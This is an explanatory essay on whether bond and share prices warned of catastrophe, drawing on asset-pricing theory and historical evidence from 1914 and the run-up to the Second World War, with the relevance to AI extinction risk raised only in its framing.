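# Do asset prices warn of catastrophe? The record from 1914 to AI extinction risk

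## How a catastrophe can show in an asset price

The price investors pay for a claim on future money depends on what they think might happen before the money is due. Wars, revolutions, epidemics and nuclear attacks can destroy the value of such claims. These are tail risks, meaning very unlikely outcomes that are very bad. Economists and historians have studied old prices of bonds, shares, options and insurance to see whether investors allowed for catastrophes before they happened, and how investors priced dangers that people feared but that never came. This record now also bears on artificial intelligence, because some commentators take calm markets as evidence that it is unlikely to kill everyone. Whether calm markets are evidence of anything depends on how a catastrophe would affect prices.

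### What a price adds up

A share is part-ownership of a company. Its holder receives dividends for as long as the company pays them and can sell the share for whatever a buyer will give, but nobody promises a fixed sum. A government bond is a loan to a state, which promises fixed payments on fixed dates. The bond's yield is the annual return it offers at its current price, so the yield rises when the price falls. A bond that pays 3 a year for ever yields 3 per cent at a price of 100, and 3.33 per cent if frightened holders sell and the price drops to 90. War threatens shares and bonds in different ways. Companies lose factories and customers, and taxes take more of their profits, though arms makers may do very well. A state at war may default on its bonds, or it may make every payment in a currency that inflation has left nearly worthless.

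One rule covers both assets. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, sets it out as follows. List every state *s* that the world might be in next period. In each, the asset has a payoff *x(s)*, which for a share means the dividend plus the resale price. Multiply the payoff by the probability *π(s)* of that state and by a weight *m(s)*, then add up:

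price = Σ π(s) × m(s) × x(s)

The weight *m* allows for time, since money next year is usually worth less than money today. It is also higher after a ruinous war than in a boom, because people value an extra pound more when they are poorer. The weights are the same for every asset, and only the payoffs differ. For an asset that pays 1 in every state, the sum is 1/(1 + r), where r is the safe interest rate. Because next year's resale price depends on the year after, applying the rule repeatedly makes a share's price equal to the discounted value of all its future dividends. A distant catastrophe therefore affects today's price, though discounting reduces the effect.

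Assets that pay badly when people are short of money sell for less than their average payoff would suggest, because risk-averse investors demand an extra return for bearing losses at such times. Cochrane (2008), surveying the field, describes the whole difficulty as finding the right measure of "bad times".

### One share and three disasters

For example, a share might trade at 100 when investors learn of a 5 per cent chance of a war within the year that would halve its value. If we ignore interest and growth, the average payoff is now 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 50 = 97.5. The expected loss is 2.5, and investors who did not mind risk would lower the price by exactly that much.

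Real investors are averse to risk. Suppose they value money twice as highly in the war as in peace. They then trade as if the chance of war were 0.10/1.05, or about 9.5 per cent, and the share falls to about 95.2, nearly twice as far as it would if they were indifferent to risk.

The figure of 95.2 measures the share against a safe bond, which frightened people also want because it pays in full during the war. If the bond's price can rise, it goes from 1 to 1.05 in this example. The share's price in today's money then stays at 100: 95 from the peaceful outcome and 0.05 × 2 × 50 = 5 from the war. Other numbers would not cancel exactly, but a growing risk of disaster can still widen the gap between shares and safe bonds while the share index itself hardly moves.

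This war is a recoverable disaster, meaning a catastrophe that markets, property rights and most investors survive. Anyone who foresaw it could have sold the share short, by borrowing it, selling it at 100 and buying it back at 50. They could also have bought a put option, which is a right to sell at a price fixed in advance, or moved into safe bonds. Because all of these trades pay, people have a reason to trade on their fears, and their trading pushes the price down beforehand.

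A market wipe-out destroys or expropriates a country's securities while investors elsewhere survive. With the same 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, but a payoff of zero, the share should fall to 95, or to about 90.5 with the double weight. This larger fall would in theory be a clearer warning, but fewer people can profit from trading on the danger. A short seller who was right about the share can't collect if the new government has seized the bank holding her winnings and the exchange that should settle her contract has closed. The trades that work are selling early and moving the money abroad, or shorting the country's bonds in a foreign city. If exchange controls trap savings at home, local investors can't escape the danger by switching assets, because every local asset carries it. The prices of local assets relative to each other may then barely change, so the place to look for fear is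 abroad, in the foreign price of the country's bonds or in its exchange rate.

In the case of extinction, the death of all humans, no asset pays anything, including shares, gold and foreign bonds. A 5 per cent chance of extinction takes the share from 100 to 95 in today's money, but it also takes a safe bond that promises 100 down to 95. One share still buys one bond, so switching between assets gains nothing. A contract that promised a fortune on the day of extinction would be worth nothing at any probability, because no holder could spend the fortune. People who expect extinction can still shift their spending from later to now by running down their savings or taking out long-term loans, and if enough of them do so, interest rates rise. A speculator could also bet that other investors will become frightened and then sell to them before extinction, but this bet loses if the fear comes too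 late or not at all.

Disasters that leave a few survivors lie between these cases, and the economist Robin Hanson has proposed a market for them. In his *Refuge Markets*, a ticket would give its holder a place in a shelter for a given period. Organisers would auction the tickets years ahead, and people could trade versions valid only if, for example, the United States and Russia had just broken off relations. The price should rise with the danger, but it would also depend on interest rates, general wealth and the number of places on offer. *Compare Refuge, Resort* therefore suggests pricing each refuge ticket in tickets to a matching holiday resort, which roughly removes the effects of wealth and interest rates. The price would still be affected by the risk that the holder cannot reach the shelter or is turned away at the door.

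Another essay, *Futarchy, Xrisks, and Near Misses*, accepts that such tickets weaken the objection that the dead cannot collect, since many disasters would leave survivors or take time to kill everyone. Its main concern is that people are irrational about these risks and that markets can do little to correct this. This seems right for ordinary securities, because traders who misjudge company earnings lose money every quarter, while those who misjudge a once-a-century event may profit for their whole careers before the error shows.

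### The efficient market hypothesis

The case for reading prices as forecasts rests on the idea of market efficiency. The Chicago economist Eugene Fama gave it its standard form in *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), which called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. Prices come to reflect information because traders compete. If public news implies that a share is worth more than its price, traders buy until the gap closes, and nobody can then rely on the same news for excess profit.

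Fama sorted the evidence by the kind of information tested. Weak-form tests check whether past prices help predict future ones, semi-strong tests check whether prices adjust to public announcements, and strong-form tests check whether some people profit from information that others lack. He found no important evidence against the hypothesis in the weak and semi-strong tests, and limited evidence against it in the strong ones. He also called it an extreme hypothesis that nobody should expect to be literally true. Two decades later, Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets: II*, added that the strict version assumes information and trading cost nothing. That condition matters for tail risks because working out the odds of a world war takes a great deal of effort, and the reward for getting them right is uncertain.

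Cochrane explains in Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* that an efficient market can crash, provided that nobody could have predicted the crash from available information. If investors had good reason to put the chance of a war at 2 per cent and the war came, they were unlucky, but the market was still efficient. Investors may also rationally pay for years to avoid a disaster that never arrives. Economists call the resulting distortion of the statistics a peso problem.

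Fama himself stressed a difficulty in testing whether a price was wrong: a researcher needs to know what the right price would have been, and that requires a theory of the weights *m*. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that an apparent failure of efficiency may only be a failure of the researcher's theory. For example, a researcher cannot tell from the share price of 95.2 alone whether investors dread war and see a 5 per cent chance of it, or are indifferent to risk and see a 9.5 per cent chance.

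### Measuring the effect of news

Because price levels are so hard to interpret, researchers often look at changes. An event study compares how prices moved around a dated piece of news with how they would normally have moved. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay 1997) describes the procedure. The researcher picks a short window around the news, often the day itself and the day after. She estimates the normal return from an earlier period, such as the 120 trading days before the window, and subtracts it from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return.

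Studies of a single company usually measure its normal return by the movement of the whole market on the same day. This doesn't work when a war moves the whole market, because subtracting the market's fall would remove the effect being measured. Studies of catastrophes mostly have to use the market's own average return instead, which is a noisier standard. Effects are also harder to detect with less frequent data. In MacKinlay's calculation for 50 securities and a true effect of 1 per cent, a standard test detects the effect 94 per cent of the time with daily prices, 35 per cent with weekly prices and only 12 per cent with monthly prices. Historians who have only monthly prices can easily miss a sizeable shock.

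A more serious weakness is that the method measures only surprise. If investors already think war is 80 per cent likely, the share from the earlier example, worth 100 in peace and 50 in war, trades at 60. The outbreak of war lowers the price to 50, a fall of one sixth, although war halves the share's value. If investors had been certain of war, its outbreak would not have moved the price at all. MacKinlay gives the example of a new regulation that politicians debate for months. Investors adjust gradually as it becomes more likely, so a researcher who studies the day of the vote finds almost no effect. Leaks have the same result. A danger that stays constant for decades produces no event to study, however large it is.

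### How far prices move on great news

In *What Moves Stock Prices?*, Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988) measured how much American share prices moved on days of major news. They took political, military and policy events between 1941 and 1987 from an almanac's chronology and kept the 49 that led the front page of the *New York Times* and that its business pages reported as having affected investors. The S&P index moved by 1.46 per cent on average, up or down, on those days, against 0.56 per cent on all days in the period. As they point out, this selection favoured events that had moved the market, so 1.46 per cent is if anything too high for major news in general.

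Individual cases vary a good deal. The index fell 4.37 per cent on the Monday after the attack on Pearl Harbor and another 3.23 per cent the next day. It fell 5.38 per cent when North Korea invaded the South. President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955 was followed by a larger one-day fall than either attack, 6.62 per cent, and the index fell 4.61 per cent after Harry Truman's unexpected election victory in 1948. It rose 0.11 per cent when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979.

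If investors were indifferent to risk, the chance of a war that halves share values would have to rise by about 1.1 percentage points in one day to move the index by 0.56 per cent. So a danger that went from zero to 1 in 100 overnight would be indistinguishable from an average day's movement. Large falls are also hard to interpret. The drop on the Korean news is as consistent with the near-certainty of a small war and higher taxes as with an 11-percentage-point rise in the chance of a war that halves share values.

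Big moves also happen without big news. Cutler and colleagues listed the fifty largest daily changes in share prices since 1946, and on several of those days the newspaper could give no explanation. On one of them, in September 1946, prices fell 6.73 per cent, more than they did after Eisenhower's heart attack. Cutler and colleagues doubted that public news about fundamentals could explain even half of the variation in share prices.

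In *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?*, Baker, Bloom and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, reading next-day press reports on all 1,179 days from 1900 to 2023 on which American shares moved by at least 2.5 per cent. Journalists attributed 9.3 per cent of these jumps to military and security actions by states, but only 3.0 per cent of those since 1980. They had no explanation for 17.4 per cent of jumps over the whole period and 10.5 per cent after 1980. Large jumps were only modestly more frequent than usual during the Second World War, which surprised the researchers. In *The Stock Market's Response to Dramatic Historical Events*, written for the US Congress three days after the attacks of 11 September, Jickling (2001) also found that shares did not consistently plunge after terrible news.

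So a flat price on a frightening day proves little until we know three things. The first is what an investor could have learned from public sources at the time. The second is how prices moved that day and in the months before, and whether the movement was larger than ordinary noise. The third is who would have been left to pay someone who bet correctly on the catastrophe, and whether the winner could have collected.

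## Bond and stock markets before the First World War

Investors before 1914 had public warnings of what a great European war would cost them. In 1885 *The Economist* published an analysis of the consequences, which the historian Niall Ferguson (2005) quotes at length in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*. Its editors expected governments to borrow heavily, continental banks to pull gold out of London, and European government bonds to fall in price. They thought war could bring Russia little but bankruptcy and possibly revolution. In 1899 the Warsaw financier Ivan Bloch estimated that securities would immediately fall by 25 to 50 per cent if war broke out. Investors therefore had some idea of how much they could lose, but they had to judge for themselves how likely the war was and when it might come.

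### Bonds in London and shares in Brussels

London was the world's biggest capital market. Foreign governments' bonds traded there alongside consols, the perpetual British government bonds that investors treated as the safest asset. *Political risk and the international bond market between the 1848 revolution* (Ferguson 2006) finds, from bond prices and financial press commentaries, that political events affected this market much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880. According to *Earning from History* (Ferguson 2008), Austrian, French, German and Russian bond prices often swung violently on political news before 1880. The crises over Morocco and the Balkans in the decade before 1914 hardly moved them. Of all the governments and colonies with bonds trading in London, only Greece and Nicaragua had to offer yields more than 2 percentage points above consols by 1913.

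Share prices in Brussels behaved differently. Belgium hardly taxed company profits or dividends, so many foreign businesses had listed there. For *Is bad news ever good for stocks*, the financial economist Gertjan Verdickt searched *The Economist* from 1885 to 1913 for articles that combined "war" or "military" with words such as "fear", "threat" or "tension". He read them and removed those about the aftermath of old wars. The monthly count was his index of threats of war. A second index, built on words such as "invasion" and "battle", tracked actual outbreaks. He compared both with the returns on Brussels-listed shares from seven countries, including France, Germany and Russia. Returns were about 3 per cent lower in months when the threat index rose, and about 9 per cent lower in months when the outbreak index rose. Shares from other European countries also fell, while those from outside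 Europe showed no effect.

Prices recovered if the threat passed, but returns stayed negative for up to a year if war broke out. In a summary of the same work, Verdickt (2019) reports that a conflict was more likely when *The Economist* had been writing more about it, so the scares had some basis. *The Effect of War Risk on Managerial and Investor Behavior* (Verdickt, 2020) found that company managers also reacted, by cutting dividends and postponing share offerings.

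These investors clearly cared about war. But the study leaves out British shares and ends in December 1913, and every war it covers stayed limited, so it can't show whether anyone allowed for a general European war. Investors may even have learned the wrong lesson from the recoveries, because for almost thirty years people who bought shares during a scare that came to nothing had tended to make money.

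### June and July 1914, week by week

On 28 June 1914 a young Bosnian Serb killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Ferguson took the yields of the great powers' bonds from *The Economist* for the weeks on either side of the assassination, in per cent a year:

| Date | Britain, 2.5% consols | France, 3% | Russia, 5% of 1822 | Austria, 4% | Germany, 3% |
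|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | 3.38 | 3.49 | 4.13 | 4.71 | 3.90 |
| 12 June | 3.39 | 3.49 | 4.13 | 4.82 | 3.90 |
| 19 June | 3.34 | 3.55 | 4.13 | 4.82 | 3.90 |
| 26 June | 3.33 | 3.59 | 4.13 | 4.71 | 3.90 |
| 3 July | 3.31 | 3.58 | 4.13 | 4.65 | 3.90 |
| 10 July | 3.30 | 3.62 | 4.13 | 4.65 | 3.92 |
| 17 July | 3.29 | 3.62 | 4.13 | 4.94 | 3.92 |
| 24 July | 3.33 | 3.69 | 4.13 | 5.00 | 3.95 |
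| 31 July | 3.55 | 3.64 | 4.24 | 5.13 | 4.11 |

Ferguson concludes that, apart from a rise in Austrian yields, nothing significant happened before the final week. On 24 July, the day after Austria-Hungary presented its ultimatum to Serbia, consols yielded 3.33 per cent, the same as two days before the assassination. Interest on first-class commercial bills, the short-term debts of merchants, rose only from 2⅜ per cent on 26 June to 2 9/16 per cent on 24 July, but reached 5 per cent a week later.

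The Austrian bond is the exception. Its yield rose from 4.65 to 4.94 per cent in the week to 17 July, so its price fell by about 6 per cent. The Vienna stock exchange began to slide in the same week, according to *Black Swans, Dragon Kings and Gray Rhinos* (Ferguson, 2020). French yields also rose, by 0.20 points between 5 June and 24 July, but half of this rise came before the assassination.

The table's Russian and French figures deserve caution. The Russian yield stays at 4.13 for eight weeks, which suggests that this bond, nearly a century old, hardly traded. The French yield falls in the week of the panic, whereas Ferguson's 2006 article, as quoted in Safehaven's *Deceived By a Mirage*, has French yields rising by 0.22 points between 22 and 30 July, and Austrian and Russian yields by nearly half a point. The table and the article roughly agree only on Britain and Germany, but both date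 the main movement to the last days of July.

William Adams Brown (1940), in *The International Gold Standard Reinterpreted, 1914-1934*, saw signs of preparation much earlier. He writes that in May and June European banks were quietly moving into assets they could quickly turn into cash, and gold was flowing to London from the United States, Germany, Egypt and South America. Nervousness about war may have caused this, but Brown compares the movements in exchange rates with those of two earlier financial crises, and Ferguson suspects that the gold left New York because Russia was building up its reserves. Whatever worried the bankers had little effect on bond prices.

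### The last week of July

The people who sold early mostly lived close to the governments that were about to fight. Immediately after the assassination, the Hamburg banker Max Warburg began selling what he could, and by 20 July the main Hamburg banks were taking measures against a panic on the local exchange. Ferguson attributes this to official hints, such as the Kaiser's request on 18 July that the Hamburg shipping magnate Albert Ballin be told of a possible mobilisation. Lord Rothschild, one of the best-connected bankers in London, wrote to his Paris relatives on 22 July that Serbia would probably back down unless Russia supported it. On 31 July he still gave some credence to rumours of peace.

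Also on 22 July, on page 19, *The Times* reported that foreign political news had depressed the stock exchange. Ferguson could trace no earlier English-language reference to the financial danger of the crisis. Until then, according to the report, investors had been concerned about possible civil conflict in Ulster. The ultimatum to Serbia followed the next day, and insurers raised their premiums on shipping. Investors across Europe then tried to turn their holdings into cash.

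Their selling hit a weak point in the financial system. Merchants all over the world paid for goods with sterling bills, which were promises to pay in London, usually three months later. London firms called acceptance houses guaranteed the bills for a fee, and discount houses bought them with money borrowed from the large banks. In late July, outstanding guarantees totalled about £350 million. If war stopped foreign merchants from sending money, the acceptance houses would have to pay in their place, so on 27 July, Brown recounts, they stopped guaranteeing new bills. But new bills were one of the main ways foreigners obtained sterling, and without them even solvent merchants struggled to pay their debts. The banks called in their loans, which forced dealers who held shares with borrowed money to sell as prices fell.

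On 29 July the price of consols dropped from above 74 to 69.5. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices, normally an eighth of a point, soon widened to a full point. According to a review of Richard Roberts's history *Saving the City* in the London Review of Books, shares in Canadian Pacific Railway fell by 15 per cent between 20 and 30 July, and shares in the copper company Rio Tinto fell by 24 per cent. The economist John Maynard Keynes had bought both, assuming that Russia and Germany would stay out of a war between Austria and Serbia.

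Prices in such a week reflect the need for cash as well as the fear of war. The dollar is the clearest case. It lost about a fifth of its value against the pound between 23 July and 4 August because Europeans were selling American securities and bringing the proceeds home, even though the United States was far from the fighting and would prove one of the best places to have money. The differences between countries' bonds may still reflect a forecast. Between 18 July and 1 August, Russian 4 per cent bonds fell by 8.7 per cent and French bonds by 7.8 per cent, but German bonds fell by only 4 per cent. Ferguson infers that London investors expected Germany to win a war in which Britain did not fight.

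### What the closures hid

The Vienna and Budapest exchanges closed on 27 July 1914. Brussels followed, then Amsterdam, Berlin and St Petersburg, and by 30 July almost every exchange on the continent had shut. Sellers from all over Europe turned to London, which closed on the morning of 31 July for the first time in its history. New York closed the same day. London did not reopen until 4 January 1915, and New York kept some trading restrictions until April.

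When trading stopped, London share prices were down just 7 per cent on the year. Official prices alone could make the outbreak of the war look like a modest setback. While the exchanges were closed, some people traded outside them, often in the street. Ferguson pieced together bond prices from scattered reports in *The Times*. By the end of 1914, British consols had fallen by 9.3 per cent, Russian bonds by 8.8 per cent, French bonds by 13.2 per cent and Austrian bonds by 23 per cent. These figures probably understate the damage, because they come from isolated deals in a market too small to absorb everything people wanted to sell. Ferguson thinks that if the exchanges had stayed open, prices would have collapsed as severely as in 1929.

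The larger losses came slowly. By 1920 an investor who had kept British government bonds had lost 46 per cent after inflation, and one who had kept British shares had lost 27 per cent. Gold had gained 37 per cent in sterling. A British investor who had moved everything into leading American shares just before the war would on average have gained 47 per cent after inflation between 1914 and 1923. Ferguson found little evidence that Londoners did this, or that anyone bought strategic commodities before the war. The street prices were also a poor guide to later losses. Russian bonds had fallen least of the four, but the Bolshevik government stopped paying on them in 1918.

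The 1914 crisis was a disaster from which British investors could recover, and a correct bet on it would have paid, but late. A speculator who had sold shares short in early July was right within a month. The exchange then postponed settlement until 18 November, and the government suspended most private debts for weeks. Whether the other party could still pay by then depended partly on the state. The Treasury issued emergency banknotes and promised to cover the Bank of England's losses on bills it took over from the market. Buying gold or American shares in June would have been safer than any contract with a London dealer.

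### Why the reaction came so late

Ferguson has suggested that plentiful money made investors complacent. Gold production was growing, nearly all of Europe's central banks had tied their currencies to gold by 1908, and commercial banks were lending more against each pound of reserves. Easy money can raise the price of risky bonds, which narrows the gap between their yields and those of safe bonds. According to *Financial Globalization and Emerging Market Bond Prices*, real improvements in the borrowing countries were an important cause of the narrowing before 1914, but a sizeable part of it remains unexplained. Other prices fit the theory badly, because plentiful money would be expected to lower the yields on safe bonds and raise share prices relative to earnings. The yield on consols had instead risen by more than a percentage point since 1897, and New York shares had dropped from 25 times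 company earnings in 1901 to less than 11 times on the eve of the war.

In the 2006 article Ferguson considered the gold standard, closer financial integration and changes in government finances, but preferred the explanation that national bond markets had become more separate. If French savers hold most of France's debt, for instance, a scare among London investors brings few sellers and the price barely moves. This might explain the weaker reactions after 1880. Ferguson concedes that it does not explain why London was so slow to react in 1914. Consols, which traded mainly in London, also hardly moved until the last week before the war.

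Many educated people also believed that modern economies had made a great war impossible. Bloch's six-volume *The Future of War* (1898) argued that new weapons would make any large war end in national bankruptcy. The journalist Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that finance now tied the great powers together so closely that an aggressor would ruin its own investors. Readers who accepted this could agree that war would be a catastrophe and still pay high prices for bonds, because they expected the cost of war to prevent it. Others took the same argument to mean that a war would have to be short. Keynes said in August 1914 that the war could not last more than a year. This belief would help explain why street prices fell by so much less than the eventual losses. But it is hard to tell how many bondholders thought this way, and a book's popularity is weak evidence of how its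 readers invested.

Keynes went further in 1937, writing that for matters such as the prospect of a European war "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". He argued that people who have to act anyway assume that the present will continue, treat existing prices as a correct summary of the future, and copy the majority. Ferguson applies this to 1914, arguing that investors knew a great war was possible but could not estimate its probability. If so, the calm markets of early July were weak evidence about the risk of war, because each investor was relying partly on prices that others had set in the same way. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the period from 1843 to 1880, when investors had no better way to calculate the odds but still marked bonds down on political news.

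The simplest explanation is that war was unlikely until late July. Roberts points out in *The unknown financial crisis of 1914* that diplomats had defused a crisis in each of the previous three summers. The decisive steps were also secret or very late. The Kaiser gave Austria a free hand on 5 July (Standpoint, *Insider War Trading*, 2014), but newspaper readers didn't learn how far Austria would go until the ultimatum. Russia began general mobilisation on 31 July, and Britain decided to fight in the first days of August. People with official contacts sold early and the wider market moved on public news, roughly as the semi-strong form of the efficient market hypothesis predicts.

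Ferguson goes further and argues that a war which surprised such well-informed investors cannot have been very probable, so most historians must be wrong to trace its causes back over decades. This reasoning assumes that investors were good judges of the odds, so it can't also be evidence that they were.

The flat yields on consols are good evidence that few investors thought a war involving Britain was probable, but investors could have become considerably more worried without a noticeable change in yields. In December 1914, with the war under way, consols were only about 9 per cent below their July price. If investors had expected a loss of that size and were indifferent to risk, a rise in the chance of war from 2 to 12 per cent would have lowered the price of consols by less than 1 per cent and raised their yield from 3.33 to about 3.36 per cent. The yield moved by more than that in a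 single ordinary week in June. Frightened people also bought consols for safety, which would have hidden some of the fear. Austrian bonds were more sensitive to the risk of war. By the same calculation, their 6 per cent fall in mid-July corresponds to a rise of about 25 percentage points in the chance of a general war, although the prospect of a small war with Serbia may account for much of the fall.

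Two economists raised doubts in comments published with Ferguson's 2008 paper, which had compared the calm in markets in 1914 with the calm after 2001. Barry Eichengreen listed three possible reasons for a calm market: the danger may be small, other influences on prices may outweigh it, or investors may suffer from "disaster myopia", a tendency to give a risk less weight the longer ago it last struck. Competition can spread disaster myopia, because a lender who charges for the risk loses business to one who ignores it. Eichengreen wanted a model that could separate the three explanations. Hélène Rey objected that Ferguson had only four cases, each with a different story, and that calm investors may be right that no war is near. She proposed measuring, over many more wars, how often prices failed to fall before a war and how often they fell when no war followed. Verdickt's study of Brussels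 is a step towards such a count for the years before 1914, but its data stop seven months before the war.

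## What government bonds showed before and during the Second World War

To study the Second World War, the economists Bruno Frey and Marcel Kucher searched bond prices for sudden, lasting shifts and then looked for what had happened in those months. An event study works in the opposite order, starting with a date the researcher already thinks is important.

They used prices from Zurich because the warring governments interfered with their own exchanges or closed them. Switzerland barely interfered with its bond market, apart from closing the exchange between 10 May and 8 July 1940, when a German invasion looked possible. Germany, Austria, France and Belgium had all borrowed there between the wars. Their bonds paid in Swiss francs, so holders had little to fear from inflation in the borrowing country and mainly had to judge whether its government would keep paying.

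### How to find a break

A structural break is a date at which a statistical test finds a lasting shift in the behaviour of a price series. Frey and Kucher (1999), in *Wars and Markets*, looked for breaks in monthly prices with this equation:

ln p(t) = β₀ + β₁ ln p(t−1) + β₂ ln m(t) + γD(t) + ε(t)

Here *p* is an index of one country's bonds, *m* is an index of all government bonds traded in Zurich, and *ε* is random noise. *D* is 0 before a certain month and 1 from that month on, so *γ* measures how far the country's bonds shifted relative to the rest of the market. The researchers moved a three-year window along the data to find periods in which a shift looked likely. Within each period, they tried each month as the point where *D* changes to 1 and kept the month with the strongest result. They judged its significance against 5,000 simulated price series with no shift.

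Their percentages are logarithmic, which exaggerates the largest falls, so −38.7 means an ordinary fall of about 32 per cent. Comparing each country with the whole market removes the effect of Swiss interest rates, but also any fear that lowers all the bonds equally, as fear of a general war might. In *History as Reflected in Capital Markets* (2000), Frey and Kucher report that the index of all government bonds fell steeply from late 1933 until the war, although the main borrowers were still paying interest and the Swiss devaluation of 1936 should have raised prices. Fear of war may have caused some of this general decline, which the tests for single countries leave out.

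### What moved prices in Zurich

For German bonds, the search produced six breaks between 1933 and 1948:

| Month | Shift in German bonds (per cent) | Event that Frey and Kucher matched to it |
|---|---|---|
| July 1936 | +7.9 | Berlin Olympics |
| March 1939 | −17.0 | German occupation of the Czech lands |
| September 1939 | −38.7 | Outbreak of war |
| December 1941 | −4.7 | American entry into the war |
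| November 1942 | −5.5 | Soviet counter-offensive at Stalingrad |
| February 1945 | −34.0 | Yalta conference |

Austrian bonds fell by 45.7 per cent when Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, and by another 46.2 per cent in September 1939. They rose by 11.5 per cent in August 1945, after the Allies agreed at Potsdam that Austria would be a separate country again. *World War II as reflected on capital markets* (Frey and Kucher, 2000) compared five countries and found that only the outbreak of war coincided with breaks in bond prices in all five. French bonds fell by 25 per cent and Belgian bonds by 10 per cent, while Swiss bonds gained 3 per cent relative to the rest of the market.

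German and Austrian bond prices show no break in May 1945, when Germany surrendered. By then the Allied armies were deep inside Germany, so bondholders learned nothing new from the surrender. German bond prices also show no break in June 1943, when Germany stopped paying interest on the bonds.

The large fall of September 1939, by contrast, suggests that the outbreak of war was still partly a surprise. If the price in February 1939 was 100, the two shifts of that year took it to about 84 in March and 57 in September. Suppose that the bonds were worth 100 in lasting peace and 57 in war. Between March and September, investors who were indifferent to risk would then have put the chance of war at about 37 per cent, by a rough calculation. February's price probably already reflected some fear of war, and if the bonds would have been worth 120 in lasting peace, the estimate rises to 57 per cent.

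This assumes that investors reacted to the outbreak in proportion to the news. Frey and Kucher point out that investors often overreact, so even an expected war could cause a break. Shares have often behaved differently from these bonds. Brune (2014) found that share prices tended to fall as a war became more likely but to rise when it broke out, and that the Second World War followed this pattern.

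Matching breaks to events is the weaker half of the method, because so much happens in a world war that some event will seem to explain any bad month. Frey and Kucher take the break of November 1942 to mean that investors foresaw the German defeat at Stalingrad three months before the surrender there. But British and American troops also landed in North Africa that month, and the British were winning at El Alamein. Frey and Kucher attribute the break of February 1945 to an Allied decision at Yalta to accept only unconditional surrender. But Roosevelt and Churchill had announced that demand at Casablanca two years earlier, and Soviet troops were invading East Prussia in February 1945. The breaks of 1938 and 1939 are much larger than those of 1941 and 1942 and easier to explain.

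### Nordic bonds from 1938 to 1940

Most historians of the Nordic countries hold that people there felt safe until very late. When Germany attacked Norway on 9 April 1940, many people in Oslo took the air-raid sirens for another drill. Waldenström and Frey (2006), in *Using Markets to Measure Pre-War Threat Assessments*, compared this view with the yields of Nordic government bonds in the countries' own markets and in neutral Stockholm. They divided each series into stretches with different average yields, at the dates that fitted the data best. Each stretch had to cover at least a tenth of the series (about 16 weeks in Stockholm), so a brief panic would not count as a break.

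The main breaks came around three events: the German-Soviet pact and the invasion of Poland in August and September 1939, the Soviet attack on Finland on 30 November, and the German attack on Denmark and Norway in April. In percentage points of yield, they were:

| Borrower and market | August–September 1939 | December 1939 | April 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, in Copenhagen | +0.51 (25 Aug), +0.71 (26 Sept) | none | no data |
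| Denmark, in Stockholm | +1.36 (22 Aug) | +2.15 (5 Dec) | +3.61 (9 Apr) |
| Norway, in Oslo | +0.38 (8 Sept) | +0.48 (11 Dec) | no data |
| Norway, in Stockholm | +2.01 (5 Sept) | +1.76 (26 Dec) | +3.33 (30 Apr) |
| Finland, in Helsinki | +0.62 (6 Sept) | no data | no data |
| Finland, in Stockholm | +8.64 (5 Sept) | +20.83 (9 Dec) | −12.98 (2 Apr) |
| Sweden, in Stockholm | +0.60 (12 Sept) | +0.44 (26 Dec) | +0.15 (9 Apr) |

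Before August 1939 the largest rise was only 0.40 points, on Danish bonds in Stockholm after Germany occupied the Czech lands. From August, yields rose well before the fighting reached these countries. Finnish bonds in Stockholm lost much of their value almost three months before the Soviet attack, whereas the Finnish government was still sending troops home from the front in the second half of November. Frey and Waldenström's *Using Financial Markets to Analyze History* (2007) likewise concludes that people at the time partly anticipated the invasion of Norway. The dates of the breaks are less reliable than their sizes. For example, the Danish breaks of 22 August and 5 December are about as close together as the rule on the minimum length of stretches allows, so the rule may have shifted one of them.

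The same news usually moved a government's bond yields much further in Stockholm than in its home market, and fourteen times as far for Finland. Waldenström and Frey attribute this mainly to governments' habit of treating foreign creditors worse than their own citizens. Investors in Oslo even became calmer after Finland and the Soviet Union made peace. Norwegian yields fell by 0.55 points there on 13 March 1940, four weeks before Germany invaded Norway, but stayed high in Stockholm.

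Waldenström and Frey also estimate how likely investors thought war was by dividing the yield just before each attack by the peak just after it. For Denmark this is 7.5 over 19, or 40 per cent, and the same method gives 35 per cent for Finland and 54 per cent for Norway. These figures are too high because bonds pay interest in peacetime too. The method would give 16 per cent for a Danish bond with no war risk and a yield of 3 per cent, roughly the level of early 1938. Subtracting 3 points from both yields lowers the Danish estimate to about 28 per cent, which still suggests considerable fear in a country that historians describe as feeling safe.

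### London from 1933 to 1939

Investors in London reacted years earlier, according to Ferguson. German bonds began to fall there almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and French bonds in 1935. Polish bonds became more volatile from the spring of 1936, and Czech bonds from the spring of 1938. The pound slipped against the dollar from February 1938 until March 1939, and the London price of gold rose 8 per cent between February and December 1938. The Bank of England was losing gold and dollars more than a year and a half before the war. The Munich agreement of September 1938, in which Britain and France let Germany take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia, stopped the losses only briefly. Ferguson suggests that investors "priced war in" at least one year ahead, and perhaps three.

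The evidence is much better for one year than for three. As Ferguson acknowledges, bonds in the 1930s also fell because governments had defaulted in the Depression or blocked payments abroad. Germany had restricted payments to foreigners since 1931, and the Nazi government tightened the rules. France devalued the franc in 1936, and investors who saw this coming would have paid less for any bond payable in francs.

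Bond prices in Zurich also give little sign that investors feared war early. German bonds recovered there in 1937 and early 1938, after Hitler had sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland, and Frey and Kucher think the growing German economy may have been the reason. Austrian bonds rose from 1933 to 1937 and fell only at the beginning of 1938, weeks before the annexation. Investors who expected a European war would be unlikely to have paid more for either. Capital flight to the United States also came late. British net assets there appear to have declined between 1936 and 1938 and jumped only in 1939.

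Fear of war was much easier to see by the autumn of 1938. *The Economist* wrote on 1 October that nearly everyone in the City of London must have seen a strong possibility of a war involving Britain. But Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, said in January 1939 that he did not believe war was likely that year.

### The right war and the wrong hedge

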